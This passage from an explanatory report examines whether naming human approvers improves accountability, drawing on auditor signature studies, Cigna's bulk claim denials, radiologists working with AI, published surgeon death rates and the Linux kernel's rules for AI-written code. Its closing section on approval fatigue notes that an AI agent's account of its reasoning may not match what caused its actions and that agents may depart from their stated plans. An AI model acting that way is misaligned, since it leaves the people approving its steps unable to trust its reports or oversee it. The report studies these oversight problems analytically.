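Because other things had changed, Carcello and Li also compared the UK companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. The results generally held up. UK abnormal accruals fell by about 4% of total assets relative to the comparison companies, according to the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues quote. This comparison removes the effect of the crisis only if the crisis affected both groups in the same way. In *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024) write that possible reasons why studies of naming disagree include the crisis and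 other parts of the Companies Act coming into force in the UK.

Liu studied the same rule in companies that had only just reached a target, where manipulation is most likely. Liu found no significant change in abnormal accruals or in "real" earnings management, in which managers change the business itself, for example by cutting research or overproducing to spread fixed costs over more goods. Liu could reproduce Carcello and Li's fall in accruals only by leaving out statistical controls for the other ways of managing earnings, so at least some of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the calculation.

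A more recent study suggests the opposite. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compares UK companies with companies in four European markets that had adopted signatures earlier, and reports that both abnormal accruals and real earnings management increased in the UK after the rule. If stricter auditors had only led managers to cut research budgets instead of using flattering estimates, abnormal accruals should have fallen while real earnings management rose. The paper suggests that the signature became a formality that reassured investors while partners remained under pressure to keep their clients, especially in industries with little risk of lawsuits. That is possible, but the UK may also have recovered from the crisis differently from the other four markets.

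So researchers have variously concluded that the same law improved audits, changed nothing, and made accounts worse. The improvement that Carcello and Li found could still be real, but it is too sensitive to the choice of companies and controls for an employer to rely on it when deciding whether to name approvers.

### The US rule with and without a comparison group

The US rule took effect in a calmer year, which makes it easier to see how a before-and-after study can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues began with a before-and-after comparison of roughly 3,000 companies. In the first year of Form AP, abnormal accruals fell slightly, there was an improvement in a score that predicts misstatements, and fees rose by almost 4%. But auditors became more likely to give an apparently wrong opinion on a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors in its accounts. Burke and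 colleagues found a similar fall in accruals and rise in fees, and took these results as support for the PCAOB's case.

Cunningham and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences to separate the rule's effect from other changes that year. They calculated how much the newly named partners' clients had changed and subtracted the change at companies that the rule should have affected less. One comparison group was large companies that had already identified their partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and posted the recording or transcript online. The other was companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule took effect.

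| Comparison companies | Measure | Change where the rule newly named the partner | Change at comparison companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had already named the partner online | Abnormal accruals, % of assets | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Had already named the partner online | Audit fees, % | +3.5 | −1.1 | +4.6 |
| Reported just before the rule | Abnormal accruals, % of assets | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
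| Reported just before the rule | Audit fees, % | +3.8 | +4.7 | −0.9 |

Only the 4.6% difference in fees is statistically significant. The bottom rows show why the simple comparison is misleading. Fees rose by 3.8% where auditors had to file the form, but they rose by even more where auditors did not yet have to, so the rise alone does not show that auditors took extra care. The fall in accruals also disappears when compared with that second group.

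Both comparisons have weaknesses. A name in the recording of a shareholders' meeting is harder to find than one in a searchable database, and companies that report in the autumn may differ from those that report in the spring. But a third comparison, with UK companies, also found no significant effect on audit quality or fees.

Cunningham and colleagues tested nine measures of quality, and eight showed no significant effect. The exception was that companies' earnings reflected bad news sooner, relative to good news. A partner who worried about their reputation might well insist on this, although accountants dispute whether the measure works. Abnormal accruals also fell at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, where a more careful partner could make the most difference. But the researchers tested about ten company characteristics like these, and some would probably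 look important by chance.

A study can find no effect because it was too small. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accruals, measured against companies that had already named their partner, ran from a fall of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%. A fall as large as the UK's 4% therefore looks unlikely in the first US year, but a modest improvement is still possible.

Other US studies found improvements. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* (Dao, Xu and Liu, 2019) linked disclosure to lower abnormal accruals and a higher likelihood that auditors would detect weak internal controls. But according to *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit* (2021), the 2019 study's data came from 2013 to 2016, before the rule, when companies could choose whether to name the partner. Companies with good audits may have been more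 willing to name theirs. The 2021 paper followed companies for up to three years after the rule and reports better audit quality and higher fees. But when it used UK companies as a comparison, the effects were no longer statistically significant.

### Why naming may have added so little

Accounting firms had said that partners were already accountable, and some evidence supports this. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, studied a period when the US public did not know which partner had led which audit. After a company restated its accounts, it was more likely to get a new partner, and so were the other companies that the same partner audited. Those other clients may not have known about the failed audit, but the accounting firm did, so firms seem to have been acting on their own records. Public naming can't add much pressure on people whose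 employer already reads the log and acts on it.

The separate form may also be a reason, since it spares partners from signing and from most of the legal risk. Bédard and colleagues could test both explanations in Canada, where regulation is less strict than in the United States and different groups of auditors came under different rules over ten years. From December 2008, auditors in Quebec had to put their permit number on the report, a pseudonym that readers can trace to a person. Auditors of Canadian companies that also had shares listed in the United States later had to file Form AP. Auditors of the remaining companies eventually had to put the partner's name in the report itself.

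Each rule covered only some auditors, so the researchers could compare Canadian companies with other Canadian companies in the same years. They also followed the permit-number rule over a longer period and included restatements among their eight measures of quality. Three of the 32 results showed a significant improvement. This is weak evidence that naming helps, because 32 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one or two significant results on average even if naming had no effect.

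This is the most useful study for an employer choosing between a pseudonym, a name in a separate database and a name on the decision itself. None of the three produced a broad improvement. The study also weakens the idea that naming failed in the United States only because American partners were already under so much pressure or because the PCAOB chose the wrong form.

### Disclosing a name and signing it

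A signed public report both discloses the auditor's identity and carries their signature, so studies of real audits can't easily separate the two effects. *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality* (2019) describes a laboratory experiment that separated them. Participants in a simulated audit market worked with neither requirement, with disclosure alone, or with disclosure and a signature. Disclosure reduced misreporting, and adding a signature reduced it further. The effects came mainly from participants who had earlier scored high on a questionnaire measuring sensitivity to social norms.

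This suggests that signing one's own name can matter even when everyone would have learned it anyway. The PCAOB had made the same argument for a signature in 2009. But misreporting is closer to dishonesty than to carelessness. A signature may discourage auditors from approving accounts they know are wrong, but do nothing for those who haven't noticed the error. People who approve AI actions will more often miss errors than knowingly approve them. The personality result also implies that a signature would help least with approvers who care least about what others expect of them.

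Evidence on experienced auditors is less encouraging. According to Dao and colleagues, Cianci and colleagues found in 2017 that partners made more "aggressive" judgments about writing down assets under either a disclosure rule or a signature rule. In accounting, "aggressive" usually describes choices that make the client's profits look better, and regulators had hoped for the opposite.

### When publishing the name would be dangerous

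Article 28 of the EU's audit directive (EUR-Lex, 2026) requires the individual auditor to sign the report. In exceptional circumstances, member states may let the signature be withheld from the public if publishing it could create an "imminent and significant threat" to someone's safety. The regulator must still know the name, so the exception limits who can see it but doesn't make the auditor anonymous.

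The directive takes a similar approach to auditors who break the rules. Authorities normally publish the offender's identity along with the penalty, but must withhold the identity if they judge beforehand that publishing it would be disproportionate.

The UK's version of the safety exception covers a serious risk of violence or intimidation and doesn't require the threat to be imminent. Under *Circumstances in which names may be omitted* (2024), the company must have reasonable grounds to believe the risk exists, pass a resolution to withhold the name, and give the name to the Secretary of State, so the government can still find the person. According to the text of the Act on Better Regulation, published copies of the report must then say that the company has passed the resolution, so readers can see that a name is missing.

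Only the company whose accounts the auditor has checked can invoke the exception, so an auditor who receives threats has to persuade the client to pass the resolution.

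## Doctors who sign for a computer's findings

A doctor at an American health insurer may sign thousands of decisions in a day, while an audit partner signs a few reports a year. In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, who do these reviews without meeting the patients.

### Fifty denials in ten seconds

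For more than a decade Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, has used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It works like this:

1. A patient has a test, and their doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the test and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of acceptable reasons for that test. The list for vitamin D tests has more than 200 diagnoses.
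3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, who can deny a whole batch of claims with one electronic signature.
5. The patient receives a letter, with that medical director's name on it, which explains that the test was not medically necessary.

The investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum revealed the process in 2023, after obtaining internal records and interviewing former staff. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a single month. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims, and the executive who designed the system said no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims.

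At 1.2 seconds each, 60,000 denials take 20 hours. Spending even one minute on each file would have taken the doctor 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. No penalty could have made this doctor read every file, because the job Cigna had set up left no time for it.

Cigna responded that the story was full of errors. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, the software approves and pays 94% of the claims automatically, and medical directors do review the rest. According to Cigna, nobody goes without care, because the patient has already had the test, and most patients pay nothing extra. If a claim is denied, Cigna says, the doctor can resubmit it with a different diagnosis code. Cigna also says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

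Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's figures. The 1.2 seconds applies to the denials, not to the 94% that no doctor needs to see. The two sides disagree about whether a medical director meaningfully reviews a claim before denying it. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

Cigna also says PxDx involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence, only "simple sorting technology". Matching codes against a list is much simpler than what a modern AI system does, but the medical director is in the same position as someone who approves an AI system's finding, and simple software should be easier to check.

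### What the name on the letter achieved

Having their names on the letters did not make the doctors check the computer's findings. Cigna also tracked the doctors by name, sending them a monthly scorecard that showed how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled. But a count of cases doesn't help a manager find bad decisions.

The name was more useful to people outside the company. A Maryland patient received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test and a denial letter signed by a medical director. The patient, a physician himself, suspected from the letter's vague wording that the signer had taken little care. Reporters looked for the signer's name in the leaked scorecard and connected the letter to some 60,000 others. They needed both documents, because the letter showed only one questionable denial and the scorecard listed numbers without identifying patients.

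Knowing the doctor's name did not win the patient his appeal to Cigna, however. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no documented deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided it was justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so most denials never reach an independent reviewer.

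A later ProPublica investigation describes a case in which knowing the reviewer's name changed the outcome. A Colorado surgeon's patient needed an operation on a torn shoulder, but a doctor working for the workers' compensation insurer advised against it. The surgeon found the reviewer's reasoning so odd that he looked up the reviewer's licence. The state medical board had barred the reviewer from performing orthopaedic surgery after two botched hip replacements. The surgeon complained, and the insurer approved the operation. An anonymous letter, or one signed with a code, would have hidden the reviewer's record.

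But naming reviewers does not force an insurer to stop using bad ones. ProPublica's *Insurers Continue to Rely on Doctors Whose Judgments Have Been Criticized* describes psychiatrists who kept reviewing claims after judges had criticised or overturned their decisions in rulings their employers could have read.

The letter also doesn't name the people who made the most important decision. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. An internal presentation estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna went ahead. The executives who chose the list had thus decided those claims before any medical director saw them, but a patient who wanted to know who was responsible would find only the medical director's name. This is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone, although the doctors here could have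 objected.

### A doctor who took too long

One of Cigna's medical directors did object, though to a different part of the work. She reviewed requests, including some for surgery and expensive drugs, that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that she read the patients' records and found serious mistakes. A nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound for a patient whose injury was in the hip. Another file listed a newborn's mother as the patient.

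This took time, and Cigna tracked it. A monthly dashboard, which more than 70 doctors could see, allotted four minutes to a request for advance approval. The reporters could reproduce most of the doctors' scores by multiplying the number of cases by the minutes allotted to each and dividing by the time worked. At four minutes each, a score of 100% over eight hours would require 120 requests. In October 2020 Cigna told this doctor to reach at least 70%, the equivalent of 84 requests a day, or risk losing her job. She refused to change how she worked, later took leave for depression, and retired in 2022.

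She repeatedly asked how Cigna measured quality and how often appeals overturned the medical directors' decisions, but says nobody would tell her. Because her name was on her decisions and her managers discussed only her speed, being identifiable gave her a reason to check less.

Cigna calls her a disgruntled former employee. It says that it doesn't allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, that the dashboard mainly helped it plan staffing, and that a doctor in a hurry would find it quicker to approve everything. Another former medical director disagreed with the last point, because the nurses supplied wording that a doctor could paste into a denial. The emails support at least part of her account. Her manager wrote in 2019 that case volume was a factor in raises and bonuses, which Cigna denies.

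### Does pushing the button count as deciding?

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Under their health plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so whenever they used PxDx. In March 2025 a federal judge rejected that reading, writing that it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He let the case continue without deciding whether the patients' account was true. He also dismissed some claims, including all those of three plaintiffs whom PxDx had not affected.

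In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides signed in August, Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties are sharing witnesses with a similar suit in Connecticut. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to ask to represent a wider class.

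The patients sued Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed the letters, so they didn't need to know who had denied their claims. The man in Kentucky, by contrast, is suing an individual detective. If the judge's reading holds, a signature without a review may also be of little help to an employer in court.

UnitedHealth and Humana face similar class actions over nH Predict, software that predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against health insurers' practices. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that those who did won about 90% of the time. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so it is misleading to call the 90% figure an error rate,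 as people often do.

The UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the software set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the software's predictions. Staff risked discipline if they missed the target, so they had a personal incentive to agree with the software, whether or not anyone else knew their names.

### New laws on signatures and names

State legislators have responded by requiring a real review. California has required a qualified doctor to make such decisions since January 2025, and Arizona has required a doctor to personally review and sign AI-based denials since July 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Bipartisan Revolt Against Algorithmic Denials*. A Louisiana bill would go further by requiring the doctor who signs to have read the patient's record, according to Becker's *Louisiana bill would require human review of AI-driven coverage denials*. It would also presume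 a denial invalid if AI materially contributed to it, unless the insurer could show documented clinical judgment that did not rely on the software.

That presumption is a form of process accountability, and it would be harder to satisfy with a signature alone. An insurer would need some record of the doctor's reasoning. Because a doctor could paste in standard wording, someone would also have to compare the explanations with the patients' files.

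Some states have removed reviewers' names from denial letters. A 2025 Maryland law replaced the name with a "unique identifier", alongside a business address and telephone number. Kentucky's legislature deleted the decision-maker's name and licence number, so the letter gives only their title and the state that licensed them. Another version of the Kentucky text would have dropped only the licence number.

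Maryland's identifier is a pseudonym. If it stays the same across letters, patients who compare them could notice that one reviewer had signed an implausible number. The Colorado surgeon looked up a reviewer's disciplinary record, but Maryland patients would need an authority to do that for them. Patients could not even tell from Kentucky's letters whether one reviewer had signed several of them.

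Washington State's rule is an example of disclosure to a regulator. Under the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 284-43-3070*, an insurer must be able to tell the state insurance commissioner, on request, the name of each expert whose advice it obtained for a denial. A regulator with that power could check qualifications and look for patterns without naming anyone publicly. But the regulator would have to request the names, and patients who suspect a problem would depend on it to do so.

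### After the killing of an insurance executive

Some legislators wanted the names removed, perhaps because they feared for staff. On 4 December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in New York. "Wanted" posters with the names and faces of other healthcare executives then appeared in the city, according to ABC News' *Companies tighten security after a health care CEO's killing*.

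Some insurers did hide names, but mainly those of their leaders. UnitedHealth removed its top executives' names, photographs and biographies from its websites. Two days after the killing, Healthcare Dive reported that Elevance had taken down its leadership page, and that CVS and Centene had removed photographs but left the biographies. Cigna, Humana and Molina had changed nothing by then.

Ordinary staff were frightened too. According to Fortune (2024), UnitedHealth Group's chief executive wrote that his colleagues had been "barraged by threats", and mentioned the people who answer calls and the nurses who visit patients at home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Independence Blue Cross encouraged its employees not to wear branded clothing in public. Removing an employee's name from a letter would not protect them when they wear a company jacket on a train, because that risk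 comes from the employer's name.

Hiding reviewers' names might protect them from a patient angry after a denial. Some treating doctors are already trying to make reviewers feel more exposed. Chaffin and Wernau describe a spine specialist who asks for the name and provider number of any insurance doctor who rejects a scan. That request is legitimate, but the same details would help someone who wanted to threaten the reviewer. Maryland's and Kentucky's laws came soon after the killing, though this may be a coincidence.

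In a state that still requires the reviewer's name, removing the leaders' names from the insurer's website makes the reviewer an easier target than the people with more power. A patient can learn who signed the denial but may no longer find on the website who runs the company that designed the process.

### When a radiologist disagrees with the AI

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, have far more opportunity to check a computer's findings than the doctors who signed PxDx denials did. Many now work with AI software that marks possible abnormalities, but the radiologist still examines the scan and signs the report. If the radiologist misses something, the patient can find out who signed and sue.

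Researchers led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University tested how jurors might judge such a radiologist. In their 2025 experiment, published in the journal *NEJM AI*, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after treatment came too late.

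The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the story. One did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found or missed the abnormality, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
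|---|---|
| No AI involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but jurors were harshest when the AI had detected the bleed, perhaps because that made it look easy to see. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as infallible, and that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it.

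The error rates matter because hindsight can mislead jurors. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans and only ten of those patients have a bleed. A radiologist would have to overrule the AI 90 times to be right every time. A juror who sees only one case, where the radiologist was wrong to overrule it, could easily conclude that the radiologist ignored an obvious warning.

A follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026 tested whether the way the radiologist worked also made a difference. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked at it before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants thought the first radiologist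 had failed in their duty to the patient, compared with 53% for the second.

These results could push a radiologist to defer to the AI. In the earlier model, an approver expects to lose *H* if an approval turns out badly, and *r* by refusing something harmless. Here, approving means declaring a scan clear, and refusing means ordering more tests. Suppose needless tests cost the radiologist 1, every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit, and losing a lawsuit costs 20. With no AI, the radiologist loses 56% of these lawsuits, so *H* is 11.2 and it makes sense to clear a scan if the chance of a bleed is below 8.2%. If the AI has flagged the scan, the radiologist loses 75% of them, so *H* rises to 15 and the threshold falls to 6.3%.

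A radiologist might take the AI's flag into account and still think the chance of a bleed is only 7%. Without the added legal risk they would clear the scan, but with it they order more tests. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the follow-up, and everyone pays for it through the cost of healthcare.

An all-clear from the AI has the opposite effect. A radiologist who agrees with it loses slightly less often than one who had no AI, and so has slightly less reason to look for something the AI missed. Together, the two effects would encourage commission and omission errors.

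The double reading may counteract this. If the radiologist loses 53% of the time, the threshold is 8.6%, about what it was without AI. Reading the scan first also lets the radiologist form an opinion before the AI can influence it. But reading twice takes more time. The experiment also measured only how jurors judged the radiologist, so it doesn't show that a second reading catches more bleeds.

The researchers did not observe radiologists at work in either experiment. The participants read a short summary rather than sitting through a trial, and most real malpractice cases settle out of court. Radiologists may not know how jurors would react, or may care much more about the patient than about a lawsuit. The pressure to defer is therefore a plausible prediction from the results, but the researchers did not measure it.

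### Surgeons with published death rates

Doctors can also escape blame by avoiding the cases most likely to go wrong. One medical director in ProPublica's investigation had given up obstetrics after a malpractice suit and told a regulator the suit was the reason. Researchers have looked for this kind of avoidance among surgeons whose patients' death rates are public.

New York's health department began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in 1990. It meant to keep the figures for individual surgeons confidential, but the newspaper *Newsday* sued and obtained them the next year. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues, 1994) reported that the death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.2% in 1989 to 2.5% in 1992. But *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality After Cardiac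 Surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) found a similar fall in Massachusetts, which did not publish such figures at the time.

A death rate can also fall because surgeons turn away the sickest patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested for this by comparing New York and Pennsylvania, which published death rates, with other states. Because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack, the study followed all elderly heart attack patients as well as those who had bypass surgery. After publication, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to heart attack patients, which suggests that surgeons were avoiding difficult cases. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall, costs rose and outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients.

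Later evidence is more mixed. Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012), in *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, studied a procedure that opens blocked arteries without surgery. They found that 37.7% of elderly heart attack patients had the procedure in states that published results, compared with 42.7% in nearby states that did not. Overall death rates were about the same, so some of the patients doctors avoided treating may not have needed the procedure.

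England began publishing named surgeons' results for planned bowel cancer operations in 2013. *Effect of Public Reporting of Surgeons' Outcomes* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) found that the share of patients having a major operation was about 63% both before and after publication began. The death rate predicted from patients' condition also stayed at 2.7%, so surgeons had not switched to safer patients. The actual death rate within 90 days fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, faster than the existing trend. This is the most encouraging result for public naming in medicine, but the study had no comparison group without publication, so something else that changed in 2013 may explain the fall.

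Risk adjustment may partly explain why surgeons don't always avoid sick patients. Statisticians use each patient's age, illnesses and other details to estimate their chance of dying, then compare how many of a surgeon's patients died with how many were expected to. Suppose one surgeon operates on 100 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying, and two die. Another operates on 100 patients who each have a 6% risk, and five die. The second surgeon has a higher death rate but had fewer deaths than the six expected, while the first had twice as many as expected. With a good adjustment, taking a high-risk patient need not damage a surgeon's record.

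The adjustment can only include what somebody has recorded. If a surgeon sees that a patient is too frail for an operation but the data don't show it, the surgeon can still improve their own record by refusing to operate. It may be better to leave extreme cases out of the figures. New York did this for heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood. McCabe, Waldo and colleagues found in *Treatment and Outcomes of Acute Myocardial Infarction Complicated by Shock* (2016) that more of these patients had their arteries opened after the change.

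Risk adjustment also can't remove luck. If a thousand equally good surgeons each did 100 operations with a 2% risk of death, about 130 of them would have no deaths, and about 50 would have a death rate of at least 5% beside their names. People who approve an AI system's findings often handle far more cases than a surgeon, so their error rates could be more reliable if someone checks enough of their decisions to find the errors.

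## Programmers who sign off AI-written code and agents' actions

Programmers who contribute to the Linux kernel publicly sign their own names to every change they submit, unlike surgeons, whose published death rates come from records that other people keep. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's web servers and every Android phone. AI systems now write some of the kernel's code, and the project's rules specify who has to answer for it.

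### What a sign-off certifies

Kernel developers email each other proposed changes, called patches, with a description of each. The developer ends the description with a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives a name and an email address. By adding this line, they agree to the Developer Certificate of Origin. They certify that they wrote the patch, or have the right to pass on someone else's work, and that the project may distribute it under its licence. They also accept that the project will indefinitely keep a public record of the contribution, including their name.

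The certificate covers where the code came from, not whether it works. People who have checked a patch for technical faults can add a separate "Reviewed-by" line.

The patch goes first to a maintainer, who looks after one part of the kernel. A maintainer who accepts it adds their own sign-off below the author's and passes it upwards, until it reaches Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes in. The kernel's policy on AI went through the same process. The record of that change, Levin (2025), has the author Sasha Levin's sign-off, followed by that of Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation.

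If someone later finds a fault, they can use software to find which patch last changed the faulty line, and the patch lists everyone who signed it. The developer who repairs the fault adds a "Fixes" line identifying the patch that caused it. Anyone can work out whose changes tend to go wrong and which maintainers let them through. A kernel patch also names the senior people who accepted it, which makes it harder to put all the blame on the most junior person. Cigna's denial letters, by contrast, named one doctor and none of the executives who had designed the process.

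The kernel used to require a real name on the sign-off. It now requires a "known identity", which can be an established pseudonym, but it still refuses anonymous contributions. Even people who work on these rules can overlook this change. In April 2026, Blake (2026) told other developers that a sign-off needed a legal name, then retracted the claim after one of them pointed out that the wording had changed.

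A known identity, even if it is a pseudonym, is enough for most of what maintainers need. They need to contact the author when something breaks and remember how the author's earlier patches turned out. A court, however, would need the legal name. A pseudonym also puts little pressure on newcomers, who have no reputation to lose and can come back under a different name. Requiring only a known identity works best for people who have used the same name for years.

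### The kernel's rules for AI-written code

In July 2025, Gilbert (2025) proposed that Linux kernel developers disclose in the patch description when a tool had generated the code. Another developer objected that kernel developers had always accepted automatically generated material, such as code tidied by formatting software, without requiring a label. At a summit later that year, the maintainers roughly agreed that a person had to be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that developers should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

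Levin wrote this up in a patch called *README: add AI Coding Assistants section*. Corbet suggested moving the text to a separate file and said he would apply the new version "if nobody screams". Nobody did. The policy came out with Linux 7.0 in 2026 as the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, and it had three main rules:

- An AI agent must not add a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the statement of origin.
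- The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.
- The patch should include an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool and the version of the model.

The second rule adds a requirement to the original certificate: someone who signs an AI-written patch is now responsible for having read it, as well as for having the right to submit it. The signed line doesn't show whether they read it.

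Other projects were stricter. It's FOSS reports that Gentoo, another Linux-based project, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. NetBSD, a separate operating system, treats such code as "tainted" and requires prior written approval from its core developers.

### Why the disclosure line failed

Linux's first two rules are still in force, but the Assisted-by line lasted only about eight months. By July 2026 several developers wanted to weaken or remove it. Christian Brauner complained that naming the model gave AI companies free advertising, and proposed that developers write "LLM", for large language model, instead. Corbet was reluctant to apply the change without wider agreement. He noted in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) that at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before accepting patches. A patch from Jeff Layton, which Pinchart (2026) quotes and answers,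 proposed dropping the requirement. Layton argued that many people ignored it and that nobody had explained what the information was for.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, answered that he didn't care which model a developer had used, but he wanted to know that they had used one so that he could review the patch accordingly. If he suspected someone was hiding it, he could ask, and if they lied, "that's on them". His argument relies on the sign-off, because developers face consequences for lying only if other people know who they are.

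Few developers complied. According to one message in the July debate, 706 patches in an early version of Linux 7.2 had the line, about 5% of the total. In October, Levin found the line on about 10% of 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3, although developers believed that AI use was much more common, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the line out deliberately. By then Kroah-Hartman also supported removing it.

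The maintainers decided to drop the requirement at their summit in Prague on 8 October. Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), overstates the change. A separate document on generated content still calls for contributors to disclose their tools, and the maintainers still want to know how a developer produced a patch. They suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, where reviewers would see it but it would stay out of the permanent description of the change.

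LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. This makes it harder to learn whether AI-written patches fail more often, but it matters less for accountability, because the sign-off still identifies the people who wrote or accepted the faulty patch. The line disclosing AI use wasn't very useful for statistics anyway, since a patch without it could still have come from an AI system.

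The sign-off probably survived because a maintainer can see at once when it is missing and send the patch back, but a patch without an Assisted-by line looks like one written without AI. Including the line also invited a closer review, which gave the developers who most needed one a reason to leave the line out. An employer that asks staff to declare when they relied on an AI system's recommendation should expect the same problem, unless its software records this automatically.

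Torvalds argued against any restriction on tools and said he expects developers to "understand what they are doing". That October he posted a set of patches in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had written the implementation and tests under his direction. Slashdot reports that reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. Torvalds missed it, even though everyone in the project knows him and he has more reputation to lose than any other contributor. Other people found it because they read the code themselves.

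### Making the check easier

Linux kernel developers have also tried to reduce the work of checking. The current kernel documentation includes a procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant must try to create a reproducer, a demonstration that triggers the fault. It must then write a fix, test it, and state plainly anything it could not build or test. According to the document, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

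In the worked example at the start, approvers with a lot to lose checked carefully when a check was easy and refused when it was hard. A reproducer replaces an hour of reading with a few minutes of running a program, so it could improve reviews more than another signature would. But it only proves that the bug exists. A fix can stop the reproducer from failing and still break something else, and the maintainer has to read the code to find out.

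The procedure also forbids the assistant from sending anything itself. A person has to review each patch and decide whether to submit it before a maintainer spends time on it.

### Clicking "allow" all day

A kernel developer can spend a week on a finished patch and knows that experts will read it in public, whereas a programmer using an AI agent on their own computer sees and approves one step at a time. The agent asks to run a command, the programmer clicks "allow", and soon afterwards it asks to edit a file. The programmer usually has nobody to consult, and their work waits until they answer.

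Programmers often stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that frequent requests are only part of the problem, because the user is also trying to get a job done while supervising the agent. To judge a request properly, the user would need to remember the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the command might affect. Agents produce this information faster than anyone can read it, and some of it is misleading, because an agent's account of its reasoning may not match what caused its actions.

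Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts. Research reviewed by Mitchell and colleagues found that these developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are reasonable most of the time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault, which is when a human approver is most needed.

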